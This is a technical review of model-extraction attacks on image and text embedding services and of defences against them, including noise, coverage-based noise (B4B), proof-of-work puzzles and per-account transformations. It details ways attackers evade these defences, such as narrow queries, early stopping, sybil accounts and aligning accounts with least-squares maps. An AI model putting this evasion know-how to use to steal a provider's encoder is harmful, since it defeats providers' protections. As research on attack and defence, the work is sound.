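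The effect of rounding to a given number of decimals depends on the scale of the embeddings. In a text embedding of length 1 with 3,072 numbers, a typical entry is about 0.018, so rounding to one decimal would turn almost all of them into zero and ruin the service. Rounding to two decimals would rotate the vector by about 9 degrees. The small search model that MongoDB's researchers distilled was off by 17 degrees on average and still searched well, so customers and attackers would probably notice little difference.

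### Perturbations optimized to spoil training

An optimized perturbation tries to avoid the averaging problem by pushing each embedding in a deliberately chosen direction. The provider can't see the attacker's surrogate, so it trains a stand-in, *f′*, by attacking its own encoder. For every query it then looks for the change *δ* that makes the attacker's loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; d\big(f_t(x)+\delta,\,f'(x)\big)+\lambda\,d\big(f_t(x)+\delta,\,f'(\mathcal{A}(x))\big)$$

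This is StolenEncoder's loss with the aim reversed, and *ϵ* limits the size of the change. If the loss were only the first term and the limit applied to the length of *δ*, the solution would be

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{f_t(x)-f'(x)}{\lVert f_t(x)-f'(x)\rVert}$$

The provider moves the embedding directly away from the stand-in's output, which exaggerates whatever the stand-in failed to learn. Similar inputs may well be shifted in similar ways, in which case averaging doesn't remove the shifts.

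Liu and colleagues gave the provider a large advantage by assuming that it knew the attacker's exact training settings. They tried one limit on the length of *δ* and another on the change to any single entry. Each cell again gives the customer's accuracy, then the copy's:

| Limit on the change | STL10 target | Food101 target | CIFAR10 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 74.97 / 74.57 | 79.69 / 78.12 | 80.67 / 79.43 |
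| Length 3 | 73.59 / 73.70 | 74.11 / 72.79 | 82.43 / 71.12 |
| Length 10 | 48.28 / 53.41 | 48.14 / 51.68 | 66.91 / 57.56 |
| 0.03 per entry | 64.60 / 65.59 | 69.59 / 69.93 | 74.18 / 71.25 |
| 0.1 per entry | 49.60 / 42.65 | 49.49 / 42.07 | 56.92 / 40.27 |

A limit of 0.1 per entry did the most damage to the copies. With the Food101 encoder, it reduced the copy's score from 78.12% to 42.07%, but it also reduced the score for honest customers from 79.69% to 49.49%. Both reduced scores are far below the 71.40% of the encoder trained locally on 2,500 photographs, so a provider using this defence would be selling a worse encoder than its customers could train themselves.

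The introduction to *BESA* (2025) cites the fall from 78.12% to 42.07% to show that perturbation works, but omits how it affected customers. *BESA* also found that an attacker can undo much of the effect of such perturbations.

One defense in the table looks successful, a length limit of 3 on the CIFAR10 encoder. Customers gained almost two points while the copy fell to 71.12%, about the same as the local encoder's 71.40%, so the attacker would have gained nothing from the theft. But on the other encoders, the same limit made customers lose slightly more than the copies did. The result also depends on what the provider knows about the attack, and an attacker who used a different loss or architecture might lose less.

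The damage also depends on how the change is spread over the vector. Moving all 512 entries by 0.1 shifts the embedding by a total distance of only 2.3, less than the 3 allowed in the second row, yet it harmed both customers and attackers far more. In the rounding test, customers lost accuracy when the service discarded differences smaller than 0.1, which suggests that these differences carry useful information and that changing every entry by 0.1 hides it.

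A more basic weakness is that the formula has no term for the customer, so it limits the size of the change but not the harm to honest use. According to Dziedzic and colleagues, a better version would have to misdirect the attacker's training without disrupting the training of a customer's classifier, so the provider would need a second stand-in for that classifier. The provider would also need the customer's labels, which an embedding service never sees. They suggest that the provider could consider many possible tasks or make each customer declare one, but every added task leaves less room for a change that harms the attacker. They analyzed this double optimization but did not build it.

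### Why tests of random noise seem to disagree

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested plain random noise, which lowered the accuracy of a naive attacker's copy by up to 10 points and an honest customer's accuracy by only one or two. Two later tests found no such benefit. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposed noise that grows with a customer's usage and tested constant noise as the baseline. Sha and colleagues tested constant noise against Cont-Steal.

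The table shows some of the results. The first three rows come from the 2022 test by Dziedzic's group, the next two from the B4B baseline, and the last from the test of Cont-Steal. The first five rows give accuracy on CIFAR10, and the last on STL10.

| Target trained on | Mean of noise | *σ* | Customer, before and after | Copy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 1 | 67.1 → 65.7 | 66.3 → 56.9 |
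| CIFAR10 | 0 | 1 | 66.7 → 63.9 | 66.3 → 64.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 0 | 4 | 66.7 → 63.1 | 66.3 → 63.4 |
| ImageNet | 0 | 0.1 | 90.4 → 90.2 | 65.2 → 64.9 |
| ImageNet | 0 | 10 | 90.4 → 65.1 | 65.2 → 36.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 0 | 10 | 73.4 → 9.8 | 72.9 → 41.0 |

The second column explains most of the disagreement. The gap of roughly ten points appeared only when the noise had a mean of 10, which added about 10 to every entry of every embedding. When the same researchers used zero-mean noise, the customer and the attacker lost about equally.

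In the first case, the shift seems to have lowered the copy's accuracy much more than the randomness did. Accuracy stayed at about 57% as *σ* rose from 1 to 3, and was still 55.8% at 4. A customer's classifier can correct for a constant shift by adding a constant to its scores. The surrogate, however, had to learn to produce numbers around 10, and evidently learned less about the photographs as a result. But an attacker who averaged the 9,000 returned vectors would see the shift and could subtract the average before training. Search customers would also have to subtract it, because adding one large vector to every embedding pushes all cosine similarities toward 1.

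The effect of zero-mean noise depends on its size relative to the differences between embeddings. In the B4B baseline, noise of 0.1 lowered the scores of both customers and the copy by less than a point on all four tasks. Noise of 10 lowered customers' scores by 19 to 42 points and the copy's by 14 to 43. Averaging didn't cancel the noise for the copy, perhaps because the attacker saw each photograph with only one draw of noise and trained with a contrastive loss, which the argument about squared error doesn't cover. Even so, the copy scored 74.9% on the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, while the noisy service scored 65.8%.

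Dubiński and colleagues report inconsistent results on how much noise customers can tolerate. When setting the strength of their own defense, they report that accuracy drops to random guessing at a *σ* of roughly 0.5, but they also report 65.1% accuracy at a *σ* of 10. They may have trained the classifier on clean embeddings in one test and on noisy ones in the other.

The Cont-Steal test gives the clearest evidence that noise hurts customers more than attackers. At a noise level of 10, the customer's accuracy on a ten-category task fell to chance, while the copied encoder still reached 41.0%. Cont-Steal queries the service repeatedly and gets fresh noise each time, which it can average. Sha and colleagues also found that rounding had little effect on either the attack or the service. Truncation weakened the attack more than the other perturbations did, but it also badly hurt the service.

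These were all image classification tasks. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) tested noise in text search, adding it to the embeddings of a public encoder called GTR-base to stop an attacker from reconstructing the texts. Search quality held up at *σ* = 0.1, but more noise damaged it severely. At 0.1, the reconstructions lost only 10% of their score for matching the original wording. The experiment didn't involve copying the encoder, but it suggests that search customers would tolerate little noise.

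Dziedzic and colleagues had more success when they added noise only for suspicious queries. Their service compared each new embedding with those it had already returned to the same customer, and replaced it with noise if it was too close to one of them. This cut the accuracy of a copy trained on two altered versions of each photograph from 53.1% to 41.2%, and lowered accuracy for legitimate customers by only 1.5 points. The defense would not stop StolenEncoder, because that attack never sends two versions of the same photograph.

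### What a provider could still withhold

If small changes to the vector don't work, a provider could return less information to everyone, in the extreme case by rounding each entry to just its sign. In the linear example with 1,000 inputs and 2,048 outputs, recovering each entry of the matrix to 16 binary digits took at least 33 million yes-or-no answers. A service that returned 2,048 signs per query would supply that many in 16,000 queries, compared with 1,000 queries for full numbers. If the same factor of 16 applied to OpenAI's text encoder, the queries in the attack by Tamber and colleagues would cost about $1,400 instead of $88. That is still cheap, and a surrogate trained to imitate the encoder may need far fewer than 16 digits.

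Converting embeddings into strings of zeros and ones would also make them less useful to honest customers. When Dubiński and colleagues tested this, honest users' accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.8% on CIFAR10 and from 75.5% to 68.4% on images of house numbers. With a second encoder, accuracy on house numbers fell by 11 points.

Truncating vectors offers little protection, because a shorter vector that still serves customers well also contains what an attacker needs to build a useful copy. OpenAI, for example, trained text-embedding-3-large with Matryoshka Representation Learning, which packs the most useful information into the first entries, so customers can already drop numbers from the end to save money. A provider that sold only short vectors would at least keep the remaining entries secret, and a copy trained on the short ones couldn't search an index that used the full length.

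Dubiński and colleagues also mention compressing the vectors, with either a lossy or a lossless method. Lossless compression would not hide any information from an attacker, since anyone able to use the embedding could also decompress it and train on it.

A more drastic option is to stop returning vectors. The provider would store the customer's documents, run the searches itself and return only the results. It would have to hide the similarity scores as well. Suppose an attacker can get the score of every query against every document. With the query embeddings as the rows of a matrix *Q* and the document embeddings as the rows of *D*, the table of scores is

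$$S = QD^{\top} = (QA)\,(DA^{-\top})^{\top}$$

for any invertible matrix *A*. Given at least as many independent queries and documents as the embedding has numbers, factoring *S* reveals both sets of embeddings up to an unknown linear transformation. This is the same algebra that exposed the last layer of OpenAI's language models. The attacker could then train a surrogate on the recovered vectors.

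Returning only a ranked list of the ten best documents, without scores, reveals far less than returning the embedding. Ten ranked documents out of a million can carry at most about 199 bits, while an embedding of 3,072 32-bit numbers occupies 98,304 bits. But an attacker could still train a rival search model on questions paired with their top results, because contrastive training uses such pairs. The rival model's vectors wouldn't be interchangeable with the provider's, and its quality would depend more on the attacker's own training. Customers would have to give the provider their documents and could no longer use the embeddings to train classifiers.

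## Tracking how much of the embedding space each customer has seen

If every customer receives noise strong enough to spoil a copy, the service is spoiled too. Dubiński and colleagues' defense, B4B, therefore gives some customers more noise than others. It assumes that an honest customer has one task, such as sorting photographs of clothing, and that the embeddings for this task lie close together. An attacker copying the whole encoder needs embeddings from all over the space. When the researchers projected the embeddings of four image collections onto a plane, each collection did form its own small cluster.

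The provider records how much of the space each customer has seen and adds more noise as that share grows.

### Sorting embeddings into buckets

B4B measures a customer's coverage with *locality-sensitive hashing*, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors usually share one. B4B has 4,096 buckets and fills them using random projections. In the common version of this method, the provider draws 12 random directions and computes the dot product of each embedding with all of them. The 12 results are each positive or negative, which gives 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 possible patterns, one for each bucket. A random direction separates two vectors at an angle of *θ* degrees with probability *θ*/180, so

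$$P(\text{same bucket}) = \left(1-\frac{\theta}{180}\right)^{12}$$

This is about 50% for vectors 10 degrees apart, 11% at 30 degrees and 0.02% at 90 degrees.

The provider stores one bit per bucket for each customer, 512 bytes in total, and sets a bit to 1 when one of the customer's embeddings lands in that bucket. The coverage *c* is the share of bits set to 1. Ten thousand nearly identical product photographs would hardly raise it. The provider could instead compare all of a customer's embeddings with one another, but the computation would grow with the square of the number of embeddings.

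The right number of buckets depends on the traffic. With 256 buckets, Dubiński and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs filled every one after about 50,000 queries. With 16,384, no dataset filled more than 40%. With 4,096, the datasets representing honest tasks filled less than 30% after 50,000 queries, while ImageNet filled about 80% after 100,000. The tests targeted a public encoder that was trained on ImageNet with SimSiam, a self-supervised method similar to SimCLR, and returns 2,048 numbers per image.

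### How the noise grows

The service adds random noise with mean zero to each embedding. Its standard deviation depends on the customer's coverage at that moment:

$$\sigma = \lambda\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)^{c/\beta}-1\right]$$

The provider chooses the coverage *β* that it considers too high and the noise *α* that a customer should receive there. The small number *λ* keeps the curve nearly flat at low coverage. In the main experiment, *λ* was 0.000001, *α* was 1 and *β* was 0.8. At a coverage of 0.3, the formula gives 0.000001 × (10<sup>2.25</sup> − 1), or about 0.0002. Other values are:

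| Coverage *c* | Noise *σ* |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 1 |

The noise grows about tenfold with every 13 percentage points of coverage. Constant noise of 0.1 had almost no effect on customers or copies, so a customer can fill about two thirds of the buckets before the noise matters.

The right value of *α* depends on the scale of the embeddings. The researchers raised *α* to 1,000 for DINO, a second encoder whose vectors are about 1,000 times as long.

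### Results for a single account

The table gives percent accuracy before and after the provider turned on B4B. The researchers scored the service and the copies with linear probes, and the attackers trained their copies with InfoNCE. LAION-5B is a collection of nearly six billion captioned images from the web.

| Customer and queries | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
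| Honest, own images | 90.41 → 90.24 | 95.08 → 95.05 | 75.47 → 74.96 | 91.22 → 91.70 |
| Attacker, 50,000 ImageNet | 65.20 → 35.72 | 64.90 → 31.54 | 63.10 → 19.74 | 88.50 → 70.01 |
| Attacker, 100,000 ImageNet | 68.10 → 12.01 | 63.10 → 13.94 | 61.50 → 19.96 | 89.00 → 69.63 |
| Attacker, 100,000 LAION | 64.92 → 40.96 | 62.51 → 40.69 | 59.02 → 34.43 | 84.54 → 72.92 |

Honest customers lost at most about half a point under this defense. On CIFAR10, they had lost 25 points under constant noise that did about as much damage to the copy made with 50,000 queries.

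The defense protects less than the fall to 12.01% suggests. The extra 50,000 queries left the copy barely better than guessing, which would score 10%, but the attacker doesn't have to train on them. Without the later, noisier half of the embeddings, the copy would have scored about 36%. An attacker can notice the problem by testing the copy on a few labeled images, and could then try even smaller portions of the query set.

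B4B also did much less damage when the queries came from LAION. The LAION images may have filled slightly fewer buckets, which would matter a lot because the noise at 70% coverage is less than a fifth of the noise at 80%. Most attackers could get web images more easily than the provider's own training set, so the LAION result is probably more realistic.

The provider can tighten the limits by lowering *β*. Reducing it to 0.3 cut the CIFAR10 accuracy of the copy made with 100,000 ImageNet queries to 9.57%, but honest customers' accuracy fell to 88.1%. When *α* was also reduced to 0.1, honest customers' accuracy recovered to 90.17% and the copy's remained low at 10.35%. The results with 50,000 queries were more erratic. The copy's accuracy was 30.82% when *α* was 1 and 19.95% when *α* was 0.1, even though the lower *α* adds at most about a tenth as much noise at high coverage. Differences of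 ten points between defended copies may therefore mean little. The defense worked similarly on DINO, where honest customers' accuracy went from 94.51% to 94.25% and that of the copy made with 100,000 queries fell from 75.07% to 19.27%.

### Honest customers with broad data

Some honest customers also need embeddings from across the whole space. A company building an image search engine for the web has to embed photographs of almost everything, so its queries would resemble LAION, the dataset the attacker used in the experiment above. B4B records only which buckets a customer has filled, so it would treat the company the same way as the attacker. At 80% coverage, the company would receive embeddings with noise of 1, about twice the level at which Dubiński and colleagues expect classifiers to do no better than guessing.

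The noise would also be uneven. The first documents in the company's index would get nearly clean embeddings, and the last would get very noisy ones. Every later search would begin with a noisy embedding of the user's query.

Text services have many customers of this kind. Tamber and colleagues copied OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders using passages from web pages, the same kind of text a search company would index. The B4B experiments covered only images, and their honest customers had at most about 100,000 images. A business that embeds its archive may send millions of documents, and its coverage of the embedding space can only rise as it sends more.

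A customer with several narrow tasks can have the same problem. Suppose a design agency has three unrelated projects, each of which fills a different quarter of the buckets. The provider would add noise of about 0.00007 for any one project alone. Together the projects fill 75% of the buckets, so the provider adds noise of 0.42. The provider could allow a separate account for each project, but an attacker would also ask for separate accounts.

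Dubiński and colleagues tested one collection of medium breadth, photographs of 118 dog breeds from ImageNet. It filled more buckets than CIFAR10 and fewer than the full ImageNet or LAION. The test measured only coverage, so it doesn't show how accurately a customer could tell the breeds apart, which depends on fine detail.

How much of the embedding space a dataset covers also depends on the encoder. For a small encoder trained on CIFAR10, the STL10 photographs belonged with the broad collections, although STL10 counts as an ordinary downstream task for the larger encoder. A provider therefore has to reset the limits for each encoder, which the researchers concede is hard to automate. *BESA* makes the related criticism that anomalous queries are hard to define in practice.

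### Attackers who fill few buckets

An attacker can avoid the noise by querying like an honest customer. In their earlier attack on the same SimSiam encoder, Dziedzic and colleagues also queried it with CIFAR10 photographs. CIFAR10 is one of the tasks that fill less than 30% of the buckets, so B4B would have added noise of no more than 0.0002. The table compares the copy made from those queries, without any defense, with the two ImageNet copies from the B4B experiment. All three copies used 50,000 queries and InfoNCE.

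| Queries | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no defense | 65.2 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 88.5 |
| ImageNet, B4B | 35.7 | 31.5 | 19.7 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR10, no defense | 61.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 82.1 |

The copy made with CIFAR10 queries was far better on every task than the ImageNet copy made under B4B, and it recovered most of what an undefended ImageNet attack would have gained. An attacker who cared only about CIFAR10 could do better still by using mean squared error as the loss, which gave 75.7% on that task with the same queries. Nobody has run this attack with B4B switched on, but noise of 0.0002 should make no difference, since noise of 0.1 made almost none.

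This undermines B4B's central assumption. Broad queries make better copies, as Dubiński and colleagues argue, but a surrogate can still learn a good deal about the rest of the space from narrow ones. The copy made with CIFAR10 queries, which are images of animals and vehicles, still classified 51.5% of house numbers correctly.

An attacker can also evade B4B by stopping early. Each query fills at most one new bucket, so the first 2,730 queries can't take coverage above two thirds, however varied they are, and the noise stays below 0.1. StolenEncoder and RDA used only 2,500 photographs to copy small CIFAR10 encoders, so B4B with these settings would barely have affected them. A larger encoder probably takes more queries to copy well.

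Attackers can also try to average out the noise by sending the same photograph repeatedly, since repeats fill no new buckets. If the provider always used the same noise for the same photograph, attackers could instead send slightly altered copies, which would get different noise but usually land in the same bucket.

*BESA* cleans up embeddings without repeated requests. The attacker trains 128 encoders on public images, perturbs their embeddings in the ways a provider might, and trains a network to recover the clean ones. With constant noise of about 0.45, this raised the accuracy of a StolenEncoder copy on CIFAR10 from 62.33% to 78.59%. B4B would add noise of that size at about 75% coverage, but *BESA* didn't test its attack against B4B, whose noise changes as the customer sends more queries. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked B4B directly in *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder*. They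 report that their method gets past B4B's coverage estimate, its noise and the transformations it applies to each account, and that the stolen encoder performs almost as well as the original.

### Does hiding cost the attacker anything?

Defenses that track a customer's history are older than B4B. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes one for decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, and tests it against an attacker who sends 40 irrelevant "cover" queries with each real one. Cover queries can work against a detector that looks for a high share of suspicious traffic. The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which monitors traffic to language models, caught every attack that made up at least 10% of the traffic, but only 84% of those that made up 5%. Cover queries don't help against B4B, because extra queries can't empty a bucket that earlier ones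 have filled.

The attacker has to give up useful queries instead, and experiments on language models suggest that this can make the attack much less effective. When attackers of the 2026 detector chose queries that looked more ordinary, detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the copy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) measures how much a small language model improves at mathematics when it trains on 3,000 questions and answers. On a test of only 400 problems, questions chosen with no attempt to evade detection raised the model's score by 10.4 points, while the best set that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4.

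Attackers seem to lose less by evading B4B than by facing it. Switching from ImageNet queries to CIFAR10 queries lowered the attacker's scores on the four tasks above by 3 to 12 points, while B4B lowered them by 18 to 43 points for an attacker who kept using ImageNet.

### Making customers solve puzzles

Instead of adding noise, a provider could penalize a customer by requiring them to do some computation before it returns each embedding intact. This *proof of work* was first used to protect against junk mail and floods of requests. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to protect classifiers.

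Their puzzle uses a *hash function*, which scrambles any string into a fixed number of bits that look random. The server sends the customer a string, and the customer has to find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with *k* zeros. The only known method is to try one ending after another. Each has a 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup> chance of working, so the search takes 2<sup>*k*</sup> attempts on average, or about a million when *k* = 20. The server checks the answer by computing a single hash. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, and about one puzzle in 20 takes more than three times the average number of attempts.

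A puzzle of fixed difficulty would slow honest customers and attackers alike, so Dziedzic and colleagues adjust the difficulty, *k*, to how much each customer's queries reveal about the provider's training data. The provider divides that data into separate parts and trains a classifier, called a teacher, on each. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers for digits and house numbers and 50 for CIFAR10. The teachers vote on every query. If nearly all choose the same category, no single training example can have had much influence on the answer, and the provider counts the query as revealing little. If they disagree, the answer may depend on a few examples, and the provider counts the query as revealing more. This measure comes from *differential privacy*, the mathematical study of how much an output can reveal about any one record.

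The provider adds up these costs for each customer and subtracts the total it would expect from an honest customer after the same number of queries. The expected time to solve the next puzzle grows exponentially with the difference. The provider assumes that honest customers send images like those in the training data, on which the teachers mostly agree.

The table gives the total time to get all the answers, without and with the puzzles, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on those answers. The Knockoff attacks send unfamiliar images. MixMatch sends familiar images and also trains on an equal number that it never sends.

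| Target | Queries | Seconds without | Seconds with | Copy's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 familiar (honest) | 74 | 84 | 98.4 |
| MNIST | 10,000 from ImageNet (Knockoff) | 74 | 21,283 | 98.7 |
| SVHN | 24,000 familiar (honest) | 833 | 859 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | 24,000 from ImageNet (Knockoff) | 833 | 33,413 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR10 | 9,000 familiar (honest) | 148 | 182 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR10 | 9,000 from CIFAR100 (Knockoff) | 148 | 23,921 | 64.0 |
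| CIFAR10 | 8,000 familiar (MixMatch) | 132 | 163 | 91.7 |

Knockoff became 40 to 289 times slower, while honest use took at most 24% longer. But the longest delay was only a little over nine hours. Nine hours of computing costs about $7 at the $0.74 an hour that Tamber and colleagues paid for a graphics processor, so the attack may still be cheap despite the slowdown. An attacker can also spread the puzzles over several machines.

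The puzzles have a bigger weakness against MixMatch. It produced the best copy of the CIFAR10 classifier with no more work on puzzles than an honest customer does, because it sent the kind of images that honest customers send. Like B4B, the puzzles hinder only attackers whose queries are unusual.

### Could coverage set the difficulty?

The calibration doesn't carry over to encoders because it relies on teachers voting for a category, such as cat or truck, and an encoder doesn't output categories. If a provider trained several encoders on separate parts of its data, each would also have its own coordinates, so their vectors would differ even when the encoders had learned the same things. The researchers' alternative measure for classifiers is *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many categories. It needs class probabilities, which an embedding doesn't contain.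 A provider could compute the entropy of the input image, but as Dziedzic and colleagues point out in their work on encoders, that number reflects the image and not how much information about the encoder leaks.

An encoder's provider also has no obvious baseline for honest behavior, because its customers may send almost anything, whereas a classifier's honest customers send images like its training data.

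Coverage solves the technical part of this problem, because the provider can compute it from the embeddings alone. It also takes little compute. Finding a bucket takes about a dozen dot products, whereas calculating the privacy cost raised the time to label 64 CIFAR10 images from 0.25 to 1.03 seconds. Dubiński and colleagues suggest using coverage to set a price, a waiting time, the difficulty of a puzzle or the amount of disk space a customer must reserve, but they tested it only for setting the amount of noise.

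If the provider increased the work along B4B's noise curve, a puzzle at 80% coverage would be about 5,600 times as hard as one at 30%, which corresponds to between 12 and 13 extra zeros. A puzzle that took a millisecond at 30% would take 5.6 seconds at 80%, and 100,000 embeddings at that rate would keep one processor busy for six and a half days. The embeddings would be undamaged, so a search company with broad data could still build a useful index if it did the extra computation. An attacker with the same data could do that computation too, and one who stayed within a small region would still have almost none to do.

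A higher price has the same effect without wasting electricity, and the provider keeps the money. Tamber and colleagues' queries to OpenAI cost $88. A surcharge that multiplied that by 100 would raise the bill to $8,800, including for an honest search company with the same documents. That might deter someone who wanted a cheap copy, but probably not a company that planned to sell embeddings.

Waiting times are easier for attackers to tolerate than for customers, because an attacker collects embeddings once and can leave a program running for weeks, while a search engine needs an embedding of each user's query within a fraction of a second. Dubiński and colleagues describe a version in which secure processor hardware certifies that the customer has waited. The server divides the delay into random pieces so that an attacker can't easily work out how the delay depends on coverage.

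All these penalties apply to individual accounts, and an attacker can open several. For classifiers, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest, as future work, penalizing each query without regard to the customer's history, so that spreading queries over several accounts wouldn't reduce the penalty. This approach can't work with coverage, because a single embedding always fills exactly one bucket. Ten accounts that each stay within a tenth of the space would all look honest, so B4B also transforms the coordinates of the embeddings differently for each account.

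## Giving each customer a differently transformed space

An attacker can keep each account's coverage low by spreading queries across several accounts, known as *sybil accounts*. Under B4B's main settings, an account's first 2,730 queries can't raise the noise above 0.1, so 37 accounts could collect 100,000 nearly clean embeddings. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its chat model, Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. With 20,000 accounts, an attacker could collect 100,000 embeddings by taking only five from each.

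In B4B, the provider picks a secret random transformation when a customer signs up and applies it to every embedding it returns to that account. Two accounts that send the same photograph get different vectors, so an attacker who simply pooled them would train the surrogate on conflicting vectors for the same image.

### The five transformations

Dubiński and colleagues looked for transformations that preserve honest customers' accuracy but are hard for an attacker to reverse. An *affine* transformation multiplies the embedding by a secret matrix and adds a secret vector. *Padding* extends the embedding with constants, and a variant inserts constants at random positions. *Shuffling* reorders the entries. The *binary* transformation divides the embedding space at random and returns a string of zeros and ones showing where the embedding falls. The provider can also combine these transformations.

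The researchers applied the transformations without noise and trained a linear probe on the results. The accuracies, in percent, for the SimSiam encoder were:

| Transformation | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.41 | 75.47 |
| Affine | 90.24 | 74.96 |
| Padding and shuffling | 90.40 | 75.47 |
| Affine, padding and shuffling | 90.18 | 74.86 |
| Binary | 88.78 | 68.42 |

Only the binary codes lowered customers' scores much. Customers scored the same with affine transformations alone as under the full defense, which also adds noise, so the noise had no measurable effect on their scores.

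Affine transformations do so little damage because a linear classifier can undo them. As shown earlier, new weights *w′* = *A*<sup>−⊤</sup>*w* compensate for an invertible matrix *A*. If the transformation also adds a vector *b*, the classifier only has to replace its constant *c* with *c* − *w′*·*b*:

$$\begin{aligned} w'\cdot(Az+b) + (c - w'\cdot b) &= (A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Az) + c \\ &= w\cdot z + c \end{aligned}$$

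### What honest customers would lose

These tests covered only classification, and search tolerates fewer transformations. Rotating the vectors or shuffling their coordinates preserves every cosine similarity. Appending constants as extra coordinates preserves the ranking if the vectors have length 1, because a cosine similarity of *r* becomes (*r* + *s*)/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the sum of the squared constants. A matrix that stretches some directions can reorder the results, as in the earlier example where a copy tripled one coordinate.

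Shifting every vector by the same amount can hurt search too. Kurilenko (2026), in *SHARD*, subtracted the average document embedding from both queries and documents. Across ten combinations of text encoder and dataset, this lowered nDCG@10 by up to 8 points. The largest loss was on a dataset with an original score of 34.6. A provider that sells embeddings for search would therefore have to avoid most affine transformations and rely on rotations.

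Customers would also find it harder to share embeddings. OpenAI tells customers they may post theirs online, and Cohere has published embeddings of whole test collections for other researchers. If every account had its own coordinates, a researcher who downloaded such a collection couldn't search it with query embeddings from their own account. Two merging companies would have the same problem with their indexes. The provider could give linked accounts the same coordinates, but it would have to make sure they didn't belong to an attacker.

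A random rotation would also make shortening vectors less useful. The first 256 numbers of an embedding from OpenAI's large model outperform the full 1,536 from its older one because the most useful information comes first. Rotating all 3,072 numbers would spread that information evenly, and cosine similarities estimated from the first 256 would then have a typical error of about 0.05, enough to reorder close results. The provider could shorten the vector before rotating it, but a customer who had stored full rotated vectors couldn't shorten them later without losing this accuracy.

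### One account is enough for a useful copy

An attacker with a single account can ignore the transformation. A surrogate trained on *Az* + *b* learns to return *Az* + *b*, and by the algebra above, a linear classifier can do as well on those vectors as on the originals. Learning the transformed vectors would be noticeably harder only if *A* shrank some directions almost to zero, which would hurt customers too.

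The transformation does restrict how an attacker can use a copied encoder. An attacker who trains a copy on one customer's embeddings can't use it to search another customer's index unless they align the two embedding spaces.

This argument rests on algebra, not a direct experiment. Dubiński and colleagues tested transformations without noise on honest customers' classifiers, but whenever they trained a copy on transformed embeddings, those embeddings also had noise added.

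### Aligning two accounts with shared queries

To pool embeddings from two accounts, an attacker can send some of the same inputs through both. If the accounts return *z*<sub>1</sub> = *A*<sub>1</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> = *A*<sub>2</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>2</sub>, then

$$z_1 = A_1A_2^{-1}z_2 + \left(b_1 - A_1A_2^{-1}b_2\right)$$

so one affine map converts the second account's vectors into the first's. The attacker can recover it from pairs of vectors, as with the linear map between a copy and its target. The shift adds one query to the minimum, so embeddings of 2,048 numbers need 2,049. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) uses the standard least-squares formula to align two image encoders in one step, without training:

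$$W = (E_2^{\top}E_2)^{-1}E_2^{\top}E_1$$

The rows of *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> are the shared inputs' embeddings from the first and second accounts, respectively. Adding a column of ones to *E*<sub>2</sub> allows for the shift.

Padding, inserting constants, shuffling and affine transformations are all affine maps, and so is any combination of them. Dubiński and colleagues argue that the many possible combinations make it impossible for an attacker to guess the right one, but the attacker can fit a single affine map without knowing which transformations the provider used. Shuffling alone is even weaker. If the entries of an embedding all differ, the attacker can recover the relative order from one shared query by matching equal numbers in the two vectors.

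For OpenAI's 3,072-number embeddings, 3,073 shared queries would cost about three cents per account if the texts were as long as those Tamber and colleagues used.

Kurilenko measured how the number of shared inputs affects the alignment, using search indexes whose owner had applied a secret rotation. The embeddings had 192 dimensions, and with 192 known pairs the attacker recovered the rotation almost exactly. With 50 pairs, the aligned vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the originals, but the right document still ranked in the top ten of 10,000 in 92.5% of cases. An attacker therefore needs far fewer pairs to identify documents than to recover accurate vectors.

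Binary codes are harder to align because no linear map converts one account's codes exactly into another's. When Dubiński and colleagues fitted linear maps between accounts, the errors were largest for binary codes, even with 10,000 shared queries.

Coverage tracking makes alignment somewhat harder because the shared queries have to be varied, and varied queries fill more buckets. But 2,049 queries can fill at most about half of B4B's 4,096 buckets, which raises the noise to only about 0.006. The account can then fill another 681 buckets before the noise reaches 0.1.

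An attacker with many accounts can align them in a chain, sharing some queries between the first and second, others between the second and third, and so on. Ten accounts need only nine maps between them, because applying two maps in succession connects the third account to the first, although errors build up along the chain. Dubiński and colleagues consider this approach impractical because they expect the number of maps to grow faster than exponentially, which seems mistaken.

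### What the sybil experiments measured

The researchers tested sybil attacks against B4B with its noise switched on and a different affine transformation for each account. The attacker sent ImageNet photographs, with about 100,000 queries in total, and used the first 10,000 in each account for alignment. The table gives the copies' accuracy in percent, with single-account attacks for comparison:

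| Accounts and queries | Defense | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100,000 | None | 68.10 | 61.50 |
| 1 × 100,000 | B4B | 12.01 | 19.96 |
| 1 × 50,000 | B4B | 35.72 | 19.74 |
| 2 × 50,000 | B4B | 39.56 | 23.41 |
| 3 × 33,300 | B4B | 33.87 | 21.16 |
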